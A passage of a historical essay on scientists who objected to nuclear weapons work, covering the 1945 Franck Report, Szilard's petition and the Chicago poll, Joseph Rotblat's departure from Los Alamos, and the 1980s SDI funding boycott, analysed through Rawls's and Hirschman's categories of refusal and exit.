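# Scientists' refusals to build weapons, from the Manhattan Project to the SDI boycott, and what they mean for AI researchers

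## The two weapons programmes and the ways of refusing

Some scientists who objected to a weapon have refused to help build it, or have advised their governments not to use it. Three cases are especially well known. In 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that was designing the first atomic bombs. In June 1945 the Franck Report, written by seven scientists at a sister laboratory in Chicago under the physicist James Franck, advised the US government against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. Forty years later, thousands of American researchers pledged to take no money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against nuclear missiles. Researchers who build advanced AI systems now face a similar choice, and some have signed pledges or resigned. The older cases are useful because their outcomes are known, but the people in them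 did rather different things, and the atomic bomb project and SDI had little in common.

### The Manhattan Project and SDI

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, grew out of fear of Germany. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with help from the Hungarian refugee physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Roosevelt that uranium research might lead to extremely powerful bombs and that the German government was probably supporting such research. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, Roosevelt approved uranium research that October because he thought the United States could not risk letting Hitler alone have the bomb. The Army took charge in 1942. It built plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to separate uranium isotopes, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium. According to Power Magazine, the Army put the weapons laboratory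 at Los Alamos, New Mexico, under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

The Chicago Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, was older than Los Alamos. Its name was a cover for research on nuclear chain reactions, and on 2 December 1942 its scientists started the world's first nuclear reactor. From 1943 the work shifted to plutonium production, and many of the staff moved to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. The Met Lab's role shrank, and the Department of Energy notes that morale suffered. This may partly explain why doubts about the bomb surfaced in Chicago. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) points out that the scientists there had more time and distance for second thoughts than their colleagues at the other sites.

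*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) called fear of Germany the "main motivation" of the scientists who had pressed for the project. The German effort had failed by mid-1942 without getting beyond the laboratory, but according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Americans had little reliable intelligence about it until late in the war. People on the project therefore worked at full speed for more than two years against a competitor that had already dropped out. Anyone who had joined only out of fear of Germany would eventually have to ask whether to stay.

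President Ronald Reagan announced SDI in a television address on 23 March 1983. He called on the scientific community, "those who gave us nuclear weapons", to find the means of making those weapons "impotent and obsolete". The text, *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), describes a system that could destroy ballistic missiles in flight, so that American safety would no longer depend on the threat of retaliation. Reagan expected this to take "probably decades". The press and the public soon called the programme Star Wars. According to the encyclopedia entry *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, the Defense Department chartered the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) in April 1984 to run the research and determine whether such a defence was feasible. Its director, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, answered to the president and the secretary of defense and, according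 to the U.S. Air Force's *Lieutenant General James A. Abrahamson*, selected the key research programmes. The scientists who boycotted SDI refused SDIO funding.

In *A Shield in Space?*, Lakoff and York (1989) compared the origins of the two programmes. Herbert York had directed research and engineering at the Pentagon under Eisenhower and Kennedy, so he knew how such decisions were usually made. Earlier weapons projects had prominently featured fear that an enemy would get the weapon first and assurance from specialists that it would probably work. The Manhattan Project had both. SDI, in their account, came from the president and a handful of political supporters, without prior review by specialists in defence technology. It also went against the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the two superpowers had limited missile defences partly because neither knew how to build an effective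 one. Lakoff and York openly opposed SDI, however, and the idea was not Reagan's alone. *The Strategic Defense Initiative* records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had recommended more emphasis on strategic defences a month before Reagan's speech, though their recommendation was not a technical review.

These origins shaped what scientists could object to. The Chicago scientists expected the atomic bomb to work and worried about what would follow from using it. Many opponents of SDI thought that the shield would fail and that attempting it would be dangerous, and their professional knowledge bore directly on whether it would work. They could also criticise the programme in any newspaper, since it had been announced on national television. Franck's committee had written under a "secret" stamp and a warning about the Espionage Act, and the surviving original of its report is number two of six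 copies.

### Ways to refuse

*Conscientious refusal*, in the broad sense that fits scientists, means declining a request, an order or paid work for reasons of conscience, whether or not anyone else hears of it. Several of the acts that people call conscientious refusal are milder.

*Advice* is objection that people put to decision-makers while they go on working on the project. A *petition* is a written request with many signatures, and its signers also keep working. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), an appeal about the bomb dated 17 July, had 69 co-signers at the Met Lab. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, did not send it to the secretary of war until August. An assistant filed it as secret and, according to the Nuclear Museum, neither the secretary nor President Truman ever saw it.

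*Resignation* means leaving a project, either silently or in public. *Declining to join* is much harder to count, because turning down a job leaves little trace. The reasons are also often mixed, which makes it hard for an outsider to judge how much of the decision is conscience. The physicist Isidor Rabi, for example, refused to move to Los Alamos partly because he thought radar, his own field, would do more to win the war, and he still did some consulting there.

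A *pledge of non-participation* is a public promise, usually with many signatures, not to do certain work or take certain money. Signers need not have worked on the project. A pledge differs from a petition, and in 1986 Physics Today reported on both the pledge at universities and a separate petition at industrial and national laboratories. In *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), scientists who worked or had worked at such laboratories expressed "serious concerns" about SDI and disputed the impression that their profession almost unanimously supported it. A professor could forgo one source of grants and keep the job, but an employee of a weapons laboratory would probably have given up more by making the same promise. This may explain why the laboratory scientists chose a petition instead.

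The philosopher John Rawls separates conscientious refusal from civil disobedience in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, a reprint from *A Theory of Justice* (sections 55 and 56). Civil disobedience is a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. Protesters who block a road may not object to the traffic rules they are breaking. They are appealing to the majority's sense of justice, and they accept the penalty to show that they are sincere. Conscientious refusal, in Rawls's narrower sense, is noncompliance with a more or less direct legal or administrative order, such as a Jehovah's Witness's refusal to salute the flag. The Witness need not be trying to persuade anybody, may have religious reasons that the neighbours do not share, and would be content if the occasion never arose. If the noncompliance can be hidden, as it could by those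 who secretly broke the fugitive slave laws, Rawls calls it conscientious evasion.

The two also differ in timing. Rawls thinks civil disobedience is usually justified only after ordinary legal appeals have failed, but a soldier given an inherently evil order does not have to obey it while waiting for an appeal to higher authority.

Rawls says there is no sharp line in practice between civil disobedience and conscientious refusal. Henry David Thoreau refused to pay a tax because paying would have made him an agent of injustice, and then explained his refusal in print. *Conscientious refusal* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls edited by Jon Mandle and David Reidy, uses Thoreau to show that a refusal can also be part of a campaign for reform.

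Rawls's categories fit the scientists only loosely, because he was writing about people who disobey. Nobody ordered a professor to apply for SDI money, and the authorities eventually let Rotblat leave. But his distinction between stepping back for one's own reasons and appealing to others still applies. Rotblat's departure was close to what Rawls called conscientious refusal. The SDI pledge appealed to the public, as civil disobedience does, but the signers broke no law, so in Rawls's terms it was legal protest.

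The economist Albert Hirschman offered a second pair of terms in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), which asked what people do when a firm, an organisation or a country disappoints them. They can leave, which he called *exit*, or stay and complain, which he called *voice*. A customer who switches to another company's product uses exit, and one who writes an angry letter to the manufacturer uses voice. A person may use one long before the other. James Mattis resigned as US defense secretary in late 2018 after deep disagreements with President Trump, but refrained from public criticism until June 2020, according to Public Books' *Listen Closely*.

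Hirschman also saw that exit can damage voice, because if the members who care most about quality leave first, an organisation loses the people most likely to complain effectively. But he thought that a conspicuous enough exit is itself "closer to voice". He was writing about hippies, though the remark applies fairly well to a scientist who resigns at a press conference.

In these terms the three famous cases look quite unlike one another.

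| Case | Did they stop or withhold work? | Did they state their objection? | What kind of act was it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report, June 1945 | No; they stayed on the project | Yes, in secret, to the government | Advice: voice without exit |
| Rotblat's departure, 1944 | Yes; he left Los Alamos | Not to colleagues or the public | Silent resignation: exit without voice |
| SDI pledge, 1985–86 | Yes, in advance | Yes, to Congress and the public | Pledge: a collective refusal of money not yet accepted |

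Rotblat's silence was partly imposed on him. According to a summary of an interview with him at Digital Commonwealth, an online archive, US authorities nearly blocked his departure and told him not to discuss his reasons. The public first heard the story from him in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). The pledge fits Hirschman's scheme less neatly than the other two cases. Kogut, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, counted nearly 7,000 signers. Those who had never taken SDI money had nothing to exit from and were refusing it in advance.

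### What a refusal is for

People who refuse may want quite different things from it, and a refusal that fails at one may succeed at another.

The most personal aim of refusing is to avoid *complicity*, which is responsibility for a wrong through contributing to it, even when one's contribution changes nothing. A refusal with this aim succeeds as soon as the person stops working on the project, whether or not the project slows down or anyone finds out. Rotblat's departure in 1944 could achieve this, but it is hard to see how it could have achieved much else at the time, since his colleagues carried on and did not know why he had left.

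Other refusers want to slow the project by depriving it of people it needs (the *labour effect*). This effect depends on how scarce the refusers' skills are and on their *replaceability*, the extent to which somebody else does the work anyway. The promoters of the SDI pledge did not claim a large labour effect. Lisbeth Gronlund, a Cornell graduate student who gave reporters the tally of signers, thought the pledge would have some effect but conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it". The critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* hoped Congress would slow the funding.

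That hope rests on the *signal effect*, in which legislators, the public or colleagues change their minds because informed people have refused. The American Physical Society (APS), the professional body of US physicists, uses the SDI pledge as a case for teaching research ethics. Its *Interface with the Public* points out that if the signers had only wanted to avoid SDI money, they could have done so in silence. In the pledge, which APS reproduces, they promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and said that they hoped to persuade the public and Congress to withhold support. They also feared that researchers who took the money would lend their universities' reputations to the programme when it needed votes.

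A refusal can have a labour effect without a signal effect, or the reverse. An engineer with a rare skill who leaves quietly may set a project back by months without changing anyone's opinion, while a celebrated physicist who never worked on it may change opinions but cause no delay.

A signal also has to be honest to be worth much. APS raises the awkward case of a first-year graduate student who pledges to refuse SDI funds while living on her adviser's National Science Foundation grant, years before she would apply for money herself. Her pledge may be misleading, because it takes no labour away from the programme and she gives up almost nothing by signing. A congressman who read it as a sacrifice would be mistaken, though he might still learn something from it if she had studied the technical questions. APS holds that scientists should not offer what looks like an expert opinion without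 enough knowledge to back it, and a long list of signatures makes this difficult to check. One specialist in high-powered lasers is better evidence on whether a laser in orbit can destroy a missile than many physicists from other fields, but a count of signatures gives each of them equal weight.

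## The Franck Report: objecting while still at work on the bomb

James Franck secured a right to object before he started work on the bomb. After Pearl Harbor, the physicist Arthur Compton, who directed the Met Lab, asked him to head its chemistry division. Frank von Hippel recounts in *James Franck* (2010) that Franck accepted on the condition that, if the United States had a bomb ready before anyone else did, he could present his views on its use to someone at the highest level of policymaking. Von Hippel is Franck's grandson, but he takes the story from Alice Kimball Smith's 1965 history of the scientists' movement.

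Franck had worked on a new weapon before. In the First World War, the chemist Fritz Haber recruited him and other scientists into a German project to break through the Allied lines with chlorine gas. Later, at Haber's institute in Berlin, he tested gas masks and filters by sitting in a room full of poison gas with a mask on. Von Hippel suggests that this experience may have made Franck more alert to the ethics of the atomic bomb, though it would be hard to claim more.

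Franck had resigned in protest once before. When the Nazi government dismissed Jewish university staff in 1933, it at first exempted war veterans. Franck, a veteran, could have kept his chair at Göttingen, but he resigned publicly, and newspapers in several countries reported it. Forty-two Göttingen lecturers signed a letter calling the form of his resignation "tantamount to an act of sabotage". In Chicago he stayed in his job and objected through the channel he had bargained for.

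By June 1945, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had set up an Interim Committee to advise on the military and civilian uses of nuclear energy, with a Scientific Panel of four physicists: Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer. On 1 June the committee agreed that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Compton briefed the Met Lab staff on the committee's work the next day, which set off "a flurry of activity", according to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. The Nuclear Museum has Compton telling his staff what the committee had agreed, but Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, thinks that he probably knew and did not tell them. If she is right, the Chicago scientists did not know that the committee had already settled on the advice they were arguing against.

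Franck wrote a first draft on 5 June. The next day Compton appointed six panels on the postwar implications of nuclear energy and put Franck in charge of the one on social and political questions. Its other members were Leo Szilard, Glenn Seaborg, Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, J. C. Stearns and Eugene Rabinowitch. Seaborg had developed the chemical process for extracting plutonium, work that the bomb depended on. Rabinowitch drafted the final text, which the panel finished on 11 June. He later credited Franck and Szilard with the report's emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan.

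### The argument, and how its premises have held up

Franck and colleagues began by claiming that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself. British scientists already knew almost as much as the Americans. Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940, and a country covering a fifth of the world's land very probably had uranium. The committee thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Spies had helped, so the date does not show how long Soviet physicists would have needed on their own, but the forecast was still very good. According to Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, General Groves, by contrast, was secretly trying to gain control of the world's thorium supplies because he thought that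 controlling ores was the key to an American monopoly.

The committee did not think that having more bombs would make the country safe either. An enemy who expected to lose a long contest would be tempted to strike first, perhaps with bombs hidden in American cities. Ten tons of atomic explosives might destroy 500 square miles or more. The only protection they could see, if diplomacy failed, was to scatter industry and people so thinly that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking. (They gave the area of the United States as six million square miles, about twice the real figure. The version that Franck and colleagues eventually published has three million.)

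This part proved less accurate. The arms race came, and by the mid-1960s the American stockpile held more than 30,000 warheads, but nobody launched the surprise attack. One plausible reason is fear of retaliation, to which the committee had given little weight.

The remaining option was international control, which the committee thought was feasible. It sketched two schemes. Resident inspectors could ration uranium ore so that no nation had enough to make bombs, or nations could produce as much as they liked while inspectors kept track of every pound. Either scheme would need real enforcement, since "no paper agreement can be sufficient". The committee was confident that every country would want such a deal, because every country had cities that could be destroyed. In its view, "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" could prevent one.

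The whole case depends on this premise, which is also the most doubtful. David Holloway, the historian of the Soviet programme whom von Hippel quotes, argues that nothing the United States did could have dissuaded Stalin from building a bomb, because it would still have been a symbol of a state's power. Distrust also predated Hiroshima. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to share the technology openly with other nations, including the Soviet Union, as groundwork for international control. That September the two leaders signed a memorandum rejecting the idea.

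Some officials also wanted the bomb to have the effect on Moscow that the committee feared. That spring Szilard met James Byrnes, soon to be Truman's secretary of state, and by Byers's account came away with the impression that Byrnes expected the bomb to make the Russians "more manageable" in eastern Europe. The committee's warning that the bomb would alarm the Russians was unlikely to persuade an official who hoped to intimidate them.

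The remaining premise was that a surprise attack on Japan would ruin whatever trust there was. The committee asked who would believe a country that had secretly built such an indiscriminate weapon, suddenly released it, and then proposed to abolish it. It compared the bomb to poison gas, which the United States had in large stocks but did not use. Polls suggested that Americans would disapprove of using gas even to shorten the war. In a sentence that the Army later blotted out, the committee wrote that it feared other nations might come to regard the United States as "a nascent Germany".

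Some evidence supports this premise. Stalin had not given his bomb programme high priority before Hiroshima. Afterwards he reportedly told its leaders that "the balance has been destroyed", and he put Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge. But on this account Stalin was reacting to the American advantage, which a bomb exploded on a desert island would also have revealed. Such a demonstration might have reassured the neutral countries and the British without changing Stalin's response much.

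The committee therefore recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, "before the eyes of representatives of all United Nations". "United Nations" then meant the wartime alliance against Germany and Japan. The United States could afterwards offer to renounce the weapon if other countries accepted controls. The committee thought the United States might still bomb Japan if the allies and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or to evacuate a particular region.

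People usually remember the report for proposing a demonstration of the bomb, but Franck and colleagues recommended one mainly if international control was possible. If control was hopeless, they thought even a demonstration might be a mistake, because the race would start in earnest "not later than the morning after". The country would then do better to stay quiet and extend its lead, at least until it could make bomb material from thorium and ordinary uranium, which they expected to yield a substantial stockpile in five or six years. They admitted that this might also fail, because Congress might not pay for a weapon nobody had seen and leaks might start the race anyway. So even a reader who thought the Russians would never agree to control had a reason not to bomb Japan without warning. The drawback was that Washington received two contradictory pieces of advice about demonstrations, and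 choosing between them depended on a political forecast that seven scientists in Chicago were badly placed to make.

### Would a demonstration have worked?

The best-known objections to a demonstration predate the report. According to Atomic Archive, Lawrence suggested one to the Interim Committee, and the members discussed it over lunch on 31 May. They thought the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the plane, and that the weapon would lose its shock value.

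Most of these are objections to a demonstration over Japan with advance notice. If the bomb had gone off in an American desert in front of allied diplomats, nobody could have shot down the plane or moved prisoners into the target area. A dud would have been embarrassing anywhere, but the test in New Mexico on 16 July removed much of that worry for the plutonium design.

People also object that the Americans had too few bombs to waste one. They had two in early August, and a third would have been ready around the 17th or 18th. The invasion of Japan was not due until 1 November. A demonstration would therefore have delayed the Americans by a week or a few weeks, though people were dying every week that the war went on.

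It is much harder to say whether a demonstration would have moved the Japanese leadership. Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016), in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power*, consider two versions. A night explosion over Tokyo Bay, which is about 15 kilometres across, need not have damaged anything on land. But the fireball would have faded to a tenth of its peak brightness in about eight seconds, few officials would have happened to be looking, and nothing would have been left to inspect the next morning. A bomb over a mountain forest within 50 kilometres of Tokyo would have burnt and flattened trees across an area three kilometres wide. They think this might "possibly" have done as much to end the war as bombing Hiroshima, which was 700 kilometres from the capital.

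The Japanese leadership's response to Hiroshima makes any demonstration look less promising, because leaders who played down the destruction of a city could probably have done the same if the bomb had been dropped on a forest. The army got accurate reports from Hiroshima, but it reportedly told the cabinet that the explosion could have come from a conventional bomb, and it advised the public that a white cloth would protect them from the flash.

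In the note he attached to the report, Compton complained that the committee had not mentioned the American lives that the bomb would probably save by ending the war sooner. This was unfair, because the committee had written that the saving of American lives "may be outweighed" by the loss of confidence abroad. But it had not tried to estimate how many lives, and it had a convenient reason not to worry about the number, since Franck's draft of 5 June called it probable that the bomb "would not materially shorten the war".

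Historians still argue about that. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would in all probability have surrendered before November without the atomic bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion. Von Hippel and Yoshida side with the historians who think the Soviet attack on Manchuria did more than the bombs to bring about the surrender. But the emperor spoke of the "new and most cruel bomb" in his surrender broadcast and did not mention the Soviet Union. The committee's trade-off was easy if Franck was right about the end of the war, but if he was wrong, the committee was asking a government to accept more deaths among its own soldiers for an agreement that might never come.

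### The answer from Washington

Franck had bargained for a hearing at the highest level, and on 12 June he took the report to Washington. According to von Hippel, he went with Compton and Compton's deputy, found that Stimson was out of town, and left the document for him. The Nuclear Museum says that Stimson was in the capital and that an aide lied to Franck about it. In either case, Franck got no further than an assistant, and Stimson may never have read the report.

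The Scientific Panel answered on 16 June with a two-page document, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), which Oppenheimer signed for all four members. It reported that some of their colleagues wanted a purely technical demonstration, while others hoped to save American lives by immediate military use. The Panel leaned towards the second group, writing that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". But it took a small step in Franck's direction by recommending that Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China be told about the bomb before its use and asked how it might improve international relations.

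Von Hippel and Yoshida point out that the Panel had changed the audience for the demonstration. Franck's committee wanted to show the bomb to the allies so that control would be possible after the war. The Panel considered whether showing it to the Japanese would end the war, and concluded that it would not. The Interim Committee had raised this question at the meeting on 31 May, when it asked the Panel whether any demonstration could end the war without an attack on a live target. By the time Franck's report arrived, officials had already framed the problem as one about Japan, and the report's concern with the next ten years did not fit that framing.

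The Panel may not have been as united as its text suggests. On 9 August the physicist Karl Darrow wrote down his friend Lawrence's account, in which Lawrence had favoured a demonstration and debated it with the others for about an hour. Lawrence replied eight days later, after Japan had announced its surrender, that the debate had lasted more like ten minutes. The Panel also disclaimed any "special competence" in the political and military problems, and Franck's committee had said that it did not presume to speak with authority on national policy, but both groups gave political advice.

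On 21 June the Interim Committee sided with the Panel. Teaching American History's *Minutes of Meetings held at the White House* (1945) records its recommendation to use the weapon "at the earliest opportunity", without warning, on a military installation or war plant close to homes. This repeated what the committee had agreed three weeks earlier. Truman was to mention to the allies at the Potsdam conference in July that the United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon against Japan.

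Ralph Bard, the undersecretary of the navy and a member of the committee, dissented from its advice to give no warning. He wrote a memorandum, left his post on 1 July and then argued to Truman at the White House that the naval blockade had made an invasion unnecessary. Truman assured him that he had considered the matter carefully. Bard was a senior official who did not need to go through an assistant, but he had no more success than Franck. This suggests that the delivery of the report was not its main problem.

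### The July petition and the poll

Szilard had not expected much from official advice. On 3 July he drafted an appeal directly to Truman that relied more on moral argument than the report had. The first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945, reproduced by Atomic Archive), would have ruled out atomic bombs altogether "in the present phase of the war". It drew 59 signatures in Chicago, and he then softened it to win more support.

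In the final text of 17 July, the signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. They conceded that atomic attacks "may very well be an effective method of warfare". Szilard gained about ten signatures by including this concession.

Howard Gest, who signed the Szilard petition as a young chemist at Oak Ridge, later went through the originals in the National Archives. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counts about 150 signatures over several versions, including 67 from Oak Ridge. The Oak Ridge signers made a request closer to the Franck Report's, asking that the bomb be demonstrated to the peoples of the world before the Army used it "without restriction". At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating the petition.

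Army records help explain why the petition never reached Truman. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who forwarded the papers to Groves on 25 July, recommended sending them on to the president because this would help confine the activities of scientists with political ideas to "proper channels". Stimson's office kept them instead, and Captain Gordon Arneson recorded the reasons the following year. The office held that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had had their chance to be heard through the Scientific Panel, even though the Panel had rejected their view.

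Nichols also enclosed the results of a poll and claimed that most of the scientists supported the existing plans. Compton had asked Farrington Daniels, by then the Met Lab's director, to conduct the poll. According to Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists*, respondents chose which of five procedures came closest to their preference for "the way in which any new weapons that may develop should be used" in the war against Japan. Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*.

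| Procedure | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in whatever way is militarily most effective for a quick surrender at the least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
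| 4. Demonstrate the weapon publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Nearly everyone who has quoted this poll has found support in it for their own view. Nichols added the first two rows and got 61 percent for using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. *U.S. News & World Report* added the second and third rows in 1960 and got 72 percent for a demonstration first. Gizmodo's *Take the Same Ethics Poll* gives 87 percent for some sort of military use, the total of the first three rows.

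The second row is hard to interpret because "military demonstration in Japan" could mean anything from blowing up an empty naval base to destroying a city. Compton used the phrase in the second sense when he warned, in his note on the Franck Report, that without "a military demonstration" it might be impossible to impress the world with the need for sacrifices to secure peace. Some of the 69 people who chose this option may have read it his way, and others may have thought they were voting against bombing a city. We can't tell now which voters meant which. But all of them voted for a renewed opportunity to surrender before full use, and the plan of 21 June did not provide one, so Nichols was wrong to count them as supporters of that plan.

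The five options also left out the petition's proposal to publish the surrender terms first and Franck's demonstration for the allies. The question presupposed that the weapons would be used somehow. Eight section chiefs each decided which of their people to ask, and Daniels left out the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division. The date is uncertain too. Daniels's memo has the vote on "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) puts the poll before the New Mexico test, which would fit Thursday the 12th and mean that the respondents did not yet know whether the bomb worked. The safest conclusion is that only 15 percent chose the option with no demonstration or further chance to surrender, and only 13 percent wanted no military use at all.

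### Why they kept working

Franck and the other six signatories opposed the most likely use of the bomb but kept working for the project that was making it. Rotblat had left Los Alamos the year before, so leaving was possible, and why they stayed needs explaining.

The simplest reason the scientists kept working is that they did not object to the bomb's existence. In the pessimistic half of their report, they wanted the United States to continue its programme and widen its lead, which a walkout would have hindered. Even in the optimistic half, they asked the government to explode a bomb, which someone had to build.

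Stopping work would also have achieved little, since the Met Lab had finished its main tasks. The people whose departure might have delayed the bomb were at Los Alamos, where few asked whether they should continue. Shortly before his death, Richard Feynman admitted that in the rush to finish he forgot to think about why he had joined.

Secrecy also meant that a scientist who left could not explain why in public, and he would lose his access to Compton and Stimson's office. This access turned out to be of very little use, but Franck had reason to expect more, given the terms on which he had joined. Rabinowitch later described feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall". The scientists could write to Washington or go there and talk to somebody, but they never got a reaction. He was describing this after they had tried, and it was harder to foresee in early June.

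Szilard also wanted to put the scientists' opposition on record. He said in 1960 that he had doubted the petition would change anything. In his letter to colleagues at the other laboratories (Szilard 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he compared their position with that of Germans whom the world condemned for failing to protest against the Nazis. His aim was close to avoiding complicity, which Rotblat tried to do by leaving the project and Szilard by signing a document. It is debatable whether a signature is enough for someone who is still helping. Szilard seems to have wondered about this himself. He later wrote a satirical story in which the Russians try him for war crimes, and the prosecutor has his petition thrown out because he had agreed to send it through the Army.

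### After Hiroshima

The report did not affect the use of the bomb. The Interim Committee had decided before Franck's committee first met, and nobody has shown that Truman saw the argument. Truman later told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and thought it would not be enough. Clifford, whom Gest quotes, also wrote that nobody ever presented Truman with a full-scale case for one.

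The report's later influence came through the public. Once the bombs had fallen, the scientists could discuss them openly, and they already knew what they wanted to say. The Nuclear Museum treats Franck's committee as essentially the basis of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which it dates to September 1945. Rabinowitch edited the magazine until he died in 1973. In October 1945, he and the physicist John Simpson told the readers of *Life* that scientists had a moral duty to warn the public about nuclear weapons. The Chicago group and the scientists' associations at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos together became a lobby.

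Arguments from the secret report soon appeared in public testimony. The newspaper story *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea* reports that Szilard told a Senate committee the United States would need ten years and 20 billion dollars a year to disperse its industries and population, while the Soviet Union would need only two or three years. Szilard was adding a cost estimate to the Franck committee's point about scattered cities.

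The lobby first set out to defeat the May-Johnson bill, which would have given the military a large role in atomic energy. The scientists backed Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill, which put civilians in charge. In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify the Franck Report as part of this campaign. The officer who passed on the request noted that most of the information was already public. He thought the scientists wanted to show they had recognised the political problems before the bombs fell.

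The Army agreed in February but required eight changes, and Wellerstein has compared the versions. The censor made some changes for technical reasons, removing references to thorium and replacing "a million times more destructive" with "a thousand", probably to avoid hinting at the hydrogen bomb. Other changes had no technical purpose. He cut the statement that how the weapon was first revealed would be of "fateful importance", and another that a surprise attack might destroy all chance of an agreement. Where the committee had written that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", he substituted a phrase about considerations of military tactics. He also struck out the sentence about a nascent Germany so thoroughly that Wellerstein could not read it until he found an original in 2014, and Wellerstein is still not quite sure of the word "nascent". The *Bulletin* printed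 the censored text in May 1946.

McMahon's bill became law that August and created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The report appeared too late in the campaign to have contributed much to this. It probably mattered more as proof that scientists who built the bomb had predicted an arms race while the bomb was still secret.

The movement won civilian control, but Franck's committee had wanted an international authority to stop the arms race, and no agreement on one followed. In 1958 alone, with civilians in charge of making the bombs, the United States added more than 5,000 warheads to its stockpile. Seaborg, one of the committee's seven members, chaired the civilian commission from 1961 to 1971.

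## Refusing alone: Joseph Rotblat and others

Joseph Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, less than six months before Franck's committee met in Chicago. Like many of the Chicago scientists, he had worked on the bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. When he learned that Germany had given up, he asked to go home.

### Why he joined and why he left

Early in 1939, Rotblat learned from experiments in Warsaw that a splitting uranium nucleus gives off neutrons, and he realised that these might start a chain reaction fast enough to make a bomb. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled trying to push the idea out of his mind, because he did not think it was a scientist's job to make weapons of mass destruction. But he worried that German physicists might have fewer scruples.

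That August Rotblat asked his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, what to do, as he told the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989 (*Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). Wertenstein found no mistake in the calculations. He said he would not have worked on such a weapon himself, but he declined to advise Rotblat. Germany invaded Poland a few days after Rotblat got back to England and overran it within weeks, which convinced him to go ahead. In November he proposed research on the bomb to James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, under whom he worked at Liverpool.

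Rotblat justified his work on the bomb as deterrence, meant to keep anyone from using one. He reasoned that if Hitler had the bomb, Britain could stop him from using it only by having one too and threatening to retaliate. This argument worked only as long as Germany might get the bomb, so it gave Rotblat no reason to help make a weapon for use against Japan or for a later contest with the Soviet Union.

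Soon after Rotblat reached Los Alamos in early 1944, he began to doubt that the condition held. The Americans were spending enormous sums and their industries had not been bombed, yet they were still a long way from a weapon. Germany could hardly be doing better while losing the war. But Rotblat could not rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut, so he kept working, unhappily, for most of the year.

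Two things added to his unhappiness. He was lodging with the Chadwicks, and in March General Groves came to dinner. Rotblat wrote in his 1985 article that Groves said the bomb's real purpose was "to subdue the Soviets". Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front, and he felt that this purpose betrayed an ally. He also got to know Niels Bohr, who used to come to his room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news and sometimes stayed to talk about the nuclear arms race he expected between East and West. Rotblat told Sherwin that he had never thought about the bomb in those terms.

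Late in 1944 Chadwick told Rotblat that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb. Within days, Rotblat asked to leave the Manhattan Project.

Rotblat's reasoning depended a good deal on where he put the burden of proof. He thought for months that a German bomb was unlikely, but he stopped work only when somebody told him that there was none. Someone who wanted good evidence of a German bomb before working on an Allied one would have left in the spring. His caution is easy to defend, given what Hitler might have done with a bomb, but it meant that he gave the project most of a year's work after he began to think it was probably unnecessary.

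Rotblat later also gave up the argument for deterrence, which had been his reason for joining the project. According to Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, he concluded after Hiroshima that deterrence would have failed against Hitler, because Hitler would have used the bomb whatever the consequences.

### The dossier and the cover story

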